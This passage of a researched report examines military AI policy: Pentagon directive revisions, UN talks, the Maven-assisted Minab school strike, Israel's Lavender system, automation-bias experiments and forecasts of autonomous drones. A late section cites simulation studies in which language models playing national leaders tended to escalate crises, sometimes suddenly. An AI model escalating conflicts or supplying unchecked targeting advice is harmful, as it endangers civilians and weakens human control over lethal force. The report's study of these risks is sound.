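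The memorandum is more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. These terms, which followed the dispute with Anthropic, make it harder for a supplier to impose its own limits, but the government can still impose the same limits itself.

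Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried and told NOTUS that the text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons. He also thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. An army's interest in reliability offers some protection, since commanders don't want drones that attack their own troops, but it protects civilians less when a weapon works well enough to win battles and still makes mistakes.

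The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released. By law it must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee publication. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the relevant rules may stay secret.

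### A new command and a stalled bill

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy and supply drones and robots for all the armed services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

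Vincent writes that creating the command requires legislation. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the president can create it under existing law, though its planned powers over budgets and purchasing may require action by Congress. Nothing published about the command changes the approval process for autonomous weapons, but the command would give a four-star officer a strong interest in getting such weapons through that process quickly.

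Congress may turn some of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior reviews, but add more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and the military would have to keep records of target selection. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit any use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

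The rule on intervention goes well beyond the 2023 directive. Read strictly, it would exclude a drone that can no longer receive commands because of jamming, which is the main situation in which armies want autonomy. The final wording could avoid this by allowing operators to set limits before launch instead. The office that would judge the tests also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 to 212, while the Senate failed to open debate on its version and had not returned to it by mid-November. Liang describes the House committee's text as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Staff were negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed,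 who helped write the Senate rules on autonomy, is in line to chair the committee that approved them.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

A program at headquarters might spot a truck in one drone's video and send a second drone to the truck's coordinates. The second drone just flies to a point on a map, so officials who examine only that drone may overlook that software made the decision to attack.

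In its July paper, CSIS argues that the revised directive should explicitly cover software that commands weapons. Under its proposed definition, an autonomous weapon system would be any agent, whether built into a munition or commanding one as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS notes that the military still thinks of autonomous weapons as things that fly or explode, although software increasingly controls what they do.

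The existing directive partly does this. An operator has to select the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive defines an operator as a person. If a program selected the truck and nobody confirmed it, the program and the drone together would already seem to be an autonomous weapon system. An explicit rule would still help, because the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" and a supplier could argue that this exclusion covers headquarters software.

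In the same paper, CSIS also proposes a much broader rule covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would include software that only suggests targets, and perhaps even a program that decides where to send ammunition. Three senior officials could not review all of these systems twice. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the paper's call for the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now. CSIS's formal definition, limited to software that can get a target attacked without a person, is easier to apply, but it leaves out programs whose suggestions people nearly always accept.

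Just Security would keep the directive's categories but clarify them. Its main example concerns a "specific target group", which an operator may select as a whole for a semi-autonomous weapon. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The commander chose that formation, but did not necessarily authorise the swarm to hunt for individual tanks across the area.

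Under the directive's glossary, a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, so the swarm may not attack just any tank it finds. It is less clear what the swarm may do to find the right ones. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the original formation could be anywhere within an area of more than 300 square kilometres, which could also contain other tanks and perhaps vehicles that resemble them.

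Another part of the glossary, on missiles that switch on their sensors after launch, suggests an answer. It counts these missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews use procedures that maximise the chance that the sensor will see only the chosen targets. That condition would be hard for a swarm searching 300 square kilometres to meet unless another aircraft had followed the tanks throughout. Without that tracking, the swarm should probably count as autonomous and go through senior review. Just Security is right that the department should say so plainly, since a commander in battle will not have time to work it out from a glossary.

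The two proposals overlap. The Just Security proposal also calls for the new directive to specify where AI agents that plan military action belong, and it expresses doubt that rules centred on individual weapons will suit networks of connected weapons.

### Policy in Britain, Russia and China

Britain's policy on military AI, published in 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, that allows different levels of control. In June 2026, British officials were considering a proposal that would go further and stop requiring that people always choose the target. Semafor reports that other NATO countries were having similar debates. These discussions are evidence of pressure to change the rules, but not yet of a change.

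China has said in papers submitted to the CCW that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but it defines this category very narrowly. A weapon must meet all five conditions: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. A drone with a working abort command would therefore fall outside the definition, however it picked its targets. The United States places few limits on autonomous weapons in principle but requires reviews of many that fall outside China's definition. Published papers contain little about what either country's forces would do in a war, and China has not used such weapons in a major war.

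Russia has argued in the same talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and a new binding treaty is unnecessary. CSIS describes Russia as developing the V2U without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western countries have. This judgement about Russian conduct fits the reported attacks but does not establish what Russia's internal rules are.

### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one. In September 2026, its group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible international instrument. At a conference in Geneva in November, governments gave the group two more years to turn its work into an instrument, Anews reports.

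The conference did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. The experts are to recommend its legal status, and the options include a binding protocol to the convention and a non-binding declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text was "still open" and called the outcome a significant achievement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity to begin negotiating a binding treaty immediately.

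Many more states support negotiating rules on autonomous weapons than support a ban. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had called for an instrument in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 countries that have called for a ban, and many of the others could accept rules that permit most autonomous weapons.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and limiting the development and use of the rest. This would ban a drone with recognition software trained to attack people, but a Phalanx firing at missiles could stay in service. Directive 3000.09 is also stricter about weapons aimed at people than about those aimed at equipment, but it requires senior approval for them rather than banning them.

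### Arguments for and against a treaty

The best reason for a treaty is that national policies are easy to change. The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, and a president can order a new directive in one sentence. A treaty would also apply the same minimum standards to armies that have no comparable policy. It could settle disputed points of existing law, such as whether an attack begins when someone activates a weapon or when the weapon detects a target.

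Opponents reply that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and that autonomy may help armies obey it. The US government argued in 2018 that automated target identification could let weapons hit military objectives more accurately, with less harm to civilians. This may be true of some weapons in some places. It is a reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but it does little to justify a weapon whose users cannot predict its effects.

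Verification is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting, as the Altius example suggests. A treaty limiting how armies use weapons would have to rely partly on evidence gathered after an attack. Wreckage sometimes provides this evidence. Ukrainian specialists, for example, could tell from it that later V2Us had no means of receiving commands. But wreckage can't show whether an officer approved the target before launch, and an army is unlikely to hand over its mission records.

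Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW by majority vote, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but military powers could still refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, yet the treaty made the mines much harder to defend politically, and most countries gave them up. But between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The states most likely to leave a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be those expecting to fight an enemy that had never joined.

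## Why a human who approves each strike may not control it

The Pentagon says a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, and Israel's army says its analysts verify every target. These assurances are about who gives approval, but a person who approves a strike controls it only if they could notice that the target is wrong and then stop the attack. In Horowitz and Scharre's example, a person who presses a button to fire whenever a light bulb comes on approves every shot without controlling any of them. Officers who use decision-support software know much more than that person, but much of what they know comes from the software.

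### From raw data to approval

The best-known American system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Anthropic's Claude model, which is built into the system, reportedly ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

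Each step leaves something out, because no commander could read every report on a thousand sites. For a building, the process might look like this:

| Step | What the next person sees | What may have dropped out | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | An entry with a location and a type of site | Reports held in unconnected systems | A recent picture of the building |
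| Ranking | An ordered list of targets | Doubts about the entry, and sites ranked too low to appear | The age and source of the evidence |
| Recommending | A target matched with a weapon | Safer ways to attack, and reasons not to | A separate estimate of who is inside |
| Approving | A summary on a screen | The original images and reports | Time to open them, and authority to refuse |

Suppose the first entry wrongly describes a clinic as a barracks. The software ranks it as a barracks, a lawyer confirms that barracks are lawful targets, and a commander approves the strike. The targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander may all have done their jobs properly, but each relied on the same entry without checking the building. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that oversight may be illusory when people rely on the same inputs as the machine. Extra reviewers therefore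 help much more if at least one has a separate source of information.

Software that drafts the legal justification for a strike could make this worse. The reviewer receives an argument for attacking, and anyone who doubts it has to build the case against it in the time left.

### A target every 86 seconds

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign against Iran, claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Giving each target ten minutes of independent review would take about 167 hours of work, which would require 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

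The rate at which weapons hit targets does not alone prove that anyone approved strikes carelessly, because staff may have studied many of the targets long before. Armed forces keep files on fixed sites such as airfields for years, and several teams can review targets at once.

Twenty-one reviewers is not a large number for the American military. Even if three specialists each spent ten minutes on every target, 63 people could do the work in a day. If reviewers were short of time, their superiors probably assigned too few of them or gave them too little notice.

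Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of one of the strikes gave better evidence of haste. They told Bloomberg anonymously that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Those minutes were spent preparing the lists, so they don't show how long anyone took to approve a strike.

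A review done well in advance also goes out of date, which seems to be what happened in the case the officials were investigating.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website.

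The account of how it became a target comes largely from the anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the old classification into Maven, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

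Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, although it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Central Command also had a team meant to reduce harm to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had shrunk it from ten people to one. The officials said nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether one would have raised enough doubt to matter.

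If this account is right, the mistake was in the records before Maven ranked anything. A military without AI could have made the same mistake, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

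AI may still have contributed. Condensing hours of work into minutes left less time to look at a recent picture, and staff who thought the software was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves. The officials blamed both the compressed schedule and overreliance on Maven, but outsiders cannot judge how much either mattered without the full report. Former military officials have said that humans, not AI, were to blame, but this distinction is misleading because people also decided how far to rely on Maven.

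After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have caught some anomalies. So engineers could build the missing check, but it would catch a conflict only if Maven had access to both records, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep final authority over what to attack. Both may well be right, but UN investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. An officer who had only the outdated entry would have had authority over the strike but not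 enough information to control it.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. In mid-October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report on it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing, while other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. A provision in the House defence bill would require the report within 30 days of the investigation's completion, but this would achieve little if the Pentagon never declared the investigation complete.

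### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that officers using Lavender, an Israeli system, in Gaza could have looked at the underlying evidence, but their army did not require them to. The investigation is based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their phone use, contacts and other data resembled those of known militants. People above a chosen threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the system marked 37,000.

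The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each strike decision, just to confirm that the target was a man, and having "zero added value as a human".

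At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A proper check of ten minutes per name would take about 6,200 hours, or a month for 26 analysts working eight hours a day. The army may have felt it could not spare the analysts or the time.

If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that each target was a man would have removed only the women. It would not have caught cases where a militant had given his phone to his brother, one of the mistakes the officers described. They also said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. That would normally increase the share of mistakes, so the original sample could not show how accurate the later lists were.

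The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 university lecture quoted by +972 Magazine. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. The speaker did not name Lavender in the quoted passages, and stressed that people make the final decisions.

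The accounts of human review are easier to reconcile. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the military is describing how the process is supposed to work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, it attributes how the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the military's systems.

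Elliott also uses the pace of the bombing as evidence. Israel said it had attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott finds it implausible that perhaps ten lawyers on duty could have reviewed them diligently. But ten lawyers splitting the targets would have had nearly 17 minutes for each. The number of lawyers is also a guess, and Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to the article, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review. As with Iran, the pace is weak evidence unless we know what staff had checked beforehand.

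On either account, people chose the threshold and decided how much checking to require. Two of the officers also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military denies applying such blanket figures and says it assesses each strike individually. If the officers are right, a perfectly accurate Lavender would still have led to many civilian deaths, because the army had decided in advance to accept them.

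### How often people follow wrong advice

Even a reviewer with good information and enough time may not use them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Staff who assumed Maven would flag old data may have made the second kind of mistake, but the main experiments on military tasks have measured responses to wrong recommendations.

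In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

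People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more than they would with none. But these figures include people who corrected their own mistakes, so a higher rate may not mean more errors. People who had failed every practice round also changed their answers more often than those with perfect scores, which is reasonable if they were bad at the task.

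Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
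| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. This may be partly because they were better at the task. A score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that military education helped, but the experiment cannot show which part of it did, or whether the academy attracts people who are harder to sway. The cadets also volunteered,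 and no lives depended on their answers.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as aversion to algorithms, and note that it was equally common in both groups. But judging by the number of rounds they counted, the figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was correct. It is therefore poor evidence that cadets reject good advice nearly half the time.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it would be in an army whose tests are sound. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who trusted Lavender because a sample had shown 90 per cent accuracy would have been relying on a result that no longer applied once the army had lowered the threshold.

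These experiments may also understate the problem in real headquarters. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and they had the picture in front of them. With Maven or Lavender, the reviewer starts from a target the software has already proposed.

Reliable software can make people less careful. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has found nothing wrong with 500 recommendations has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Suppose better software cuts wrong recommendations from ten in every 100 to one, but reviewers now catch only 20 per cent of them instead of 80. Wrong strikes still fall from two to 0.8 per 100 recommendations, but reviewers prevent only 0.2 instead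 of eight. If AI starts to initiate more military actions, as the Pentagon's April doctrine predicts, reviewers could spend most of their time approving correct recommendations.

Too little trust in an automated system can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003, by contrast, errors by the automated systems of Patriot air-defence missiles, together with a practice of relying on automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Telling crews to distrust the machine would not have made the Vincennes disaster any less likely.

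### What would make approval meaningful

Lauren Kahn, who worked on both experiments, agrees that putting a person in the loop can create a false sense of security. But *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) also argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to deal with automation bias, because they control their own training, procedures and equipment testing. Sometimes the right procedure is not to intervene. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the computer handles the take-off more reliably. Engineers can test that computer against a clear standard of success, but no such standard exists for whether an attack is proportionate, so the officer approving it has to be able to disagree with the software.

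Screen design can make it easier for reviewers to disagree with a system's recommendation. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A targeting screen could show the target's classification alongside the date of the latest image and any conflicting reports. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. A recent image of the Minab site would have shown the football pitch, giving a reviewer a reason to question the target.

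The software should free enough staff to check targets independently. Kahn and colleagues report that, with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If the army assigned 5 per cent of the people it saved to this checking, it would have about 100 reviewers, more than enough for the 1,000 targets in the earlier calculation.

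None of this helps if commanders tell reviewers to accept whatever the software produces. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. The officers who described Lavender said they were essentially asked to treat its output as an order. Training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless they were also allowed to delay or refuse a strike without being punished for slowing the campaign.

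An army could test whether its reviewers are in control by adding known false targets to the queue, with a safeguard to remove any they approve, and counting how many they catch, both on quiet days and at the pace of the first day in Iran. Counting refusals alone would not show whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer might reject 40 of those and 48 good ones. A reviewer who rejected 88 at random would have the same refusal rate but would catch only about four of the mistakes. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published results of this kind for Maven or Lavender.

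Good results would be strong evidence that approval is meaningful when there is time to review the target, as with a building. They would be much weaker evidence when there is no time for review, as with a missile approaching a ship. A Phalanx crew's control depends mainly on what they decide before they switch the gun to automatic.

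## How writers expect the limits to change

Most forecasters expect that drones will soon depend less on a radio link. They disagree about whether the operator will then have a different role in the attack or no role at all.

### Drones without a link

Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon in September 2026 that a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones was "plausible within the next few years". McAuliffe cites jamming and the saving in personnel as reasons for the shift, and Russia's use of the V2U drone and a Ukrainian guidance module as evidence for it. The module's maker also advertises more advanced versions, including a fully autonomous one.

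McAuliffe's forecast is less bold than it sounds, because its wording could fit either launching about a thousand such drones a month or having a thousand in the air at once. Russia may already have been launching about a thousand a month in mid-2025. Keeping a thousand in the air is much harder. If each drone flew for an hour, an army would have to launch 24,000 a day to keep a thousand flying around the clock.

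McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about proportionality and civilians. Russia's stated policy would do little to prevent this, because when its officials speak of "human control", they stress being able to alter a system, switch it off or limit what it may attack. They do not insist that a person verify each target.

Ukraine's defence ministry wants every front-line drone to eventually have AI and computer vision, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове стават все по-автономни*. Drones that use them only for terminal guidance would meet that aim, so people could still choose the targets. In the same article, drone makers describe operators moving from flying a single drone to supervising several and confirming what they attack.

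One Ukrainian specialist told UNN that the operator would not disappear in the short or medium term. A drone flying 200 km by itself might go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. But the specialist also said that the operator might do no more than guide the drone to the right area, and that if the link fails there, the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone. Directive 3000.09 would probably class that drone as autonomous unless the operator had already chosen a specific target, so the specialist and McAuliffe could both turn out to be right about it.

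Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, told UNN that a person should make the final decision. This is a preference, so better software would not necessarily change it. Fire Point would probably give up little by following it, since planners can choose the targets of long-range weapons well before launch. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules for drones, told LB.ua that it was already impossible to stop the development of autonomy.

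### Dates for ground robots

Forecasts about ground robots give firmer dates, and most come from people who are selling robots or raising money for them. In September 2026 Fedorov, by then a private investor, set two goals for a new initiative called the Army of Robots. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to carry out a successful assault without infantry within 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026) adds that the team plans to invest in defence companies and start its own projects.

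Neither goal requires the robots to decide anything. The initiative's promotional video says people control the robots from a safe distance. A single kill by a humanoid would also show little about whether an army could keep a thousand of them working.

Achi Takagama, the head of Ark Robotics, expects supply robots to complete missions without direct human control within six to 12 months, according to Kurir's *UKRAJINA FORSIRA SPECIJALNO ORUŽJE KOJE SMETA RUSIMA*. Ark wants aerial drones to film the ground and send the robots enough information to plan their own routes. This would help the robots deal with hidden craters but not judge soft mud.

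Kurir also reports that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade plans to replace 30 per cent of its front-line soldiers with ground robots by the end of the year, and perhaps 80 per cent later. Even this ambitious plan would keep people involved in the fighting, because the soldiers would move back and become commanders, operators and coordinators.

### Software that directs the drones

In CSIS's July paper, Bondar and Mande describe autonomy at two levels: the drone itself, and software that combines reports from many sensors, keeps drones out of each other's way and assigns them tasks. They expect this software to select and attack targets without an operator "soon", and eventually to make decisions from detection to strike. They think truly autonomous warfare requires both levels to work together.

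The number of drones creates much of the pressure. Ukraine fields around 400 types, and Bondar and Mande think its forces would be unmanageable without common software. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, sound sensor data and civilian reports sent through a chatbot. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

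Delta is good evidence that armies want software to coordinate their drones, but weaker evidence that they will let the software choose targets. In the typical strike that Bondar and Mande describe, a commander still decides whether to attack.

This software can run on large computers, unlike a drone's, so whether a person approves its targets may depend mainly on policy. Bondar is more cautious about the drones, and said at a webinar covered in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that technology for operating with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise.

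An army could save most of its pilots' labour and still have people approve targets. Suppose 300 drones, which would otherwise need 300 pilots, each find a possible target every ten minutes, making 1,800 an hour. If checking each one takes 30 seconds, 15 reviewers can do it, and removing them too would save little more labour. Thirty seconds may be too short for a proper check, but even at five minutes each the army would need only 150 reviewers. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a good reason to automate flying, but jamming and the need for speed are better reasons to automate approval.

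### Whether combat will become too fast for people

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he described a "battlefield singularity", the point where combat moves too fast for people to respond. He expects machines to take over more kinds of combat over several decades, as they already can in missile defence. Eventually, thousands of cooperating drones on each side would react to one another along a whole front. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot intervene in the play.

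Officers may not want to give military systems more autonomy, but a faster enemy could force them to. Scharre cites Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it. The main precedent is the stock market, where trading programs react within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges now suspend trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre sees no good way to impose a similar pause in war.

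The comparison suits cyberattacks and missile defence better than drones. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 10 km. If an attack takes 30 minutes to prepare and fly and one minute to approve, removing the approval shortens it by only about 3 per cent. Removing approval matters far more when a target is visible for 20 seconds, or when two swarms are already fighting each other.

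A mistake would do the most harm in a nuclear crisis. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, so he did not report the warning as an attack. Scharre doubts that anyone could train AI to recognise a surprise nuclear attack, or verify that it had learned to, because there are no real examples.

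Some experiments support the worry about escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the risk. Both studies used simulations, so they provide little evidence of how a model would behave inside a real command system, where officers would check its advice.

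### Why war may resist automation

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect AI to make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, according to a Georgia Tech article about their work. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what kind of vehicle a picture shows. A weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgement about how much one minds getting wet. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the value of good data and clear judgement.

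Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that war rarely meets the conditions that favour machine learning. The paper lists eight, including many examples to learn from, a clear goal and a task that does not change quickly. In war, enemies adapt, and politicians and officers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. If AI made war faster, the AI's training data would also go out of date sooner.

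Lindsay jokes that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. Lindsay also revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Military software became reliable only after programmers had corrected it in the field, and a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

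Parts of this are now out of date. In 2023 Lindsay called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, "still just science fiction". Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also thinks current systems fall short of AGI, but points out that they now produce original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems and write most of the code at leading AI companies. Ukraine has also had years of fighting to collect data and correct software, which Parnas's programme never had.

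The point about judgement has held up better. An excellent model might identify who is in a truck, but a government would still have to decide how much risk to bystanders it will accept, and its ministers, officers and allies may disagree. This is a strong reason to expect automation to work badly in many places, but a weaker reason to expect armies to hold back from using it, since an army that is losing may use a weapon even if it works badly.

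### A game with two countries

A simple game shows when competition would force both sides to automate. Two countries each decide whether to keep people in control of their weapons (restraint) or automate them, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for the country choosing.

| The country's choice | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
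| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Automate with unreliable weapons | 2 | 1 |
| Automate with better weapons | 4 | 1 |

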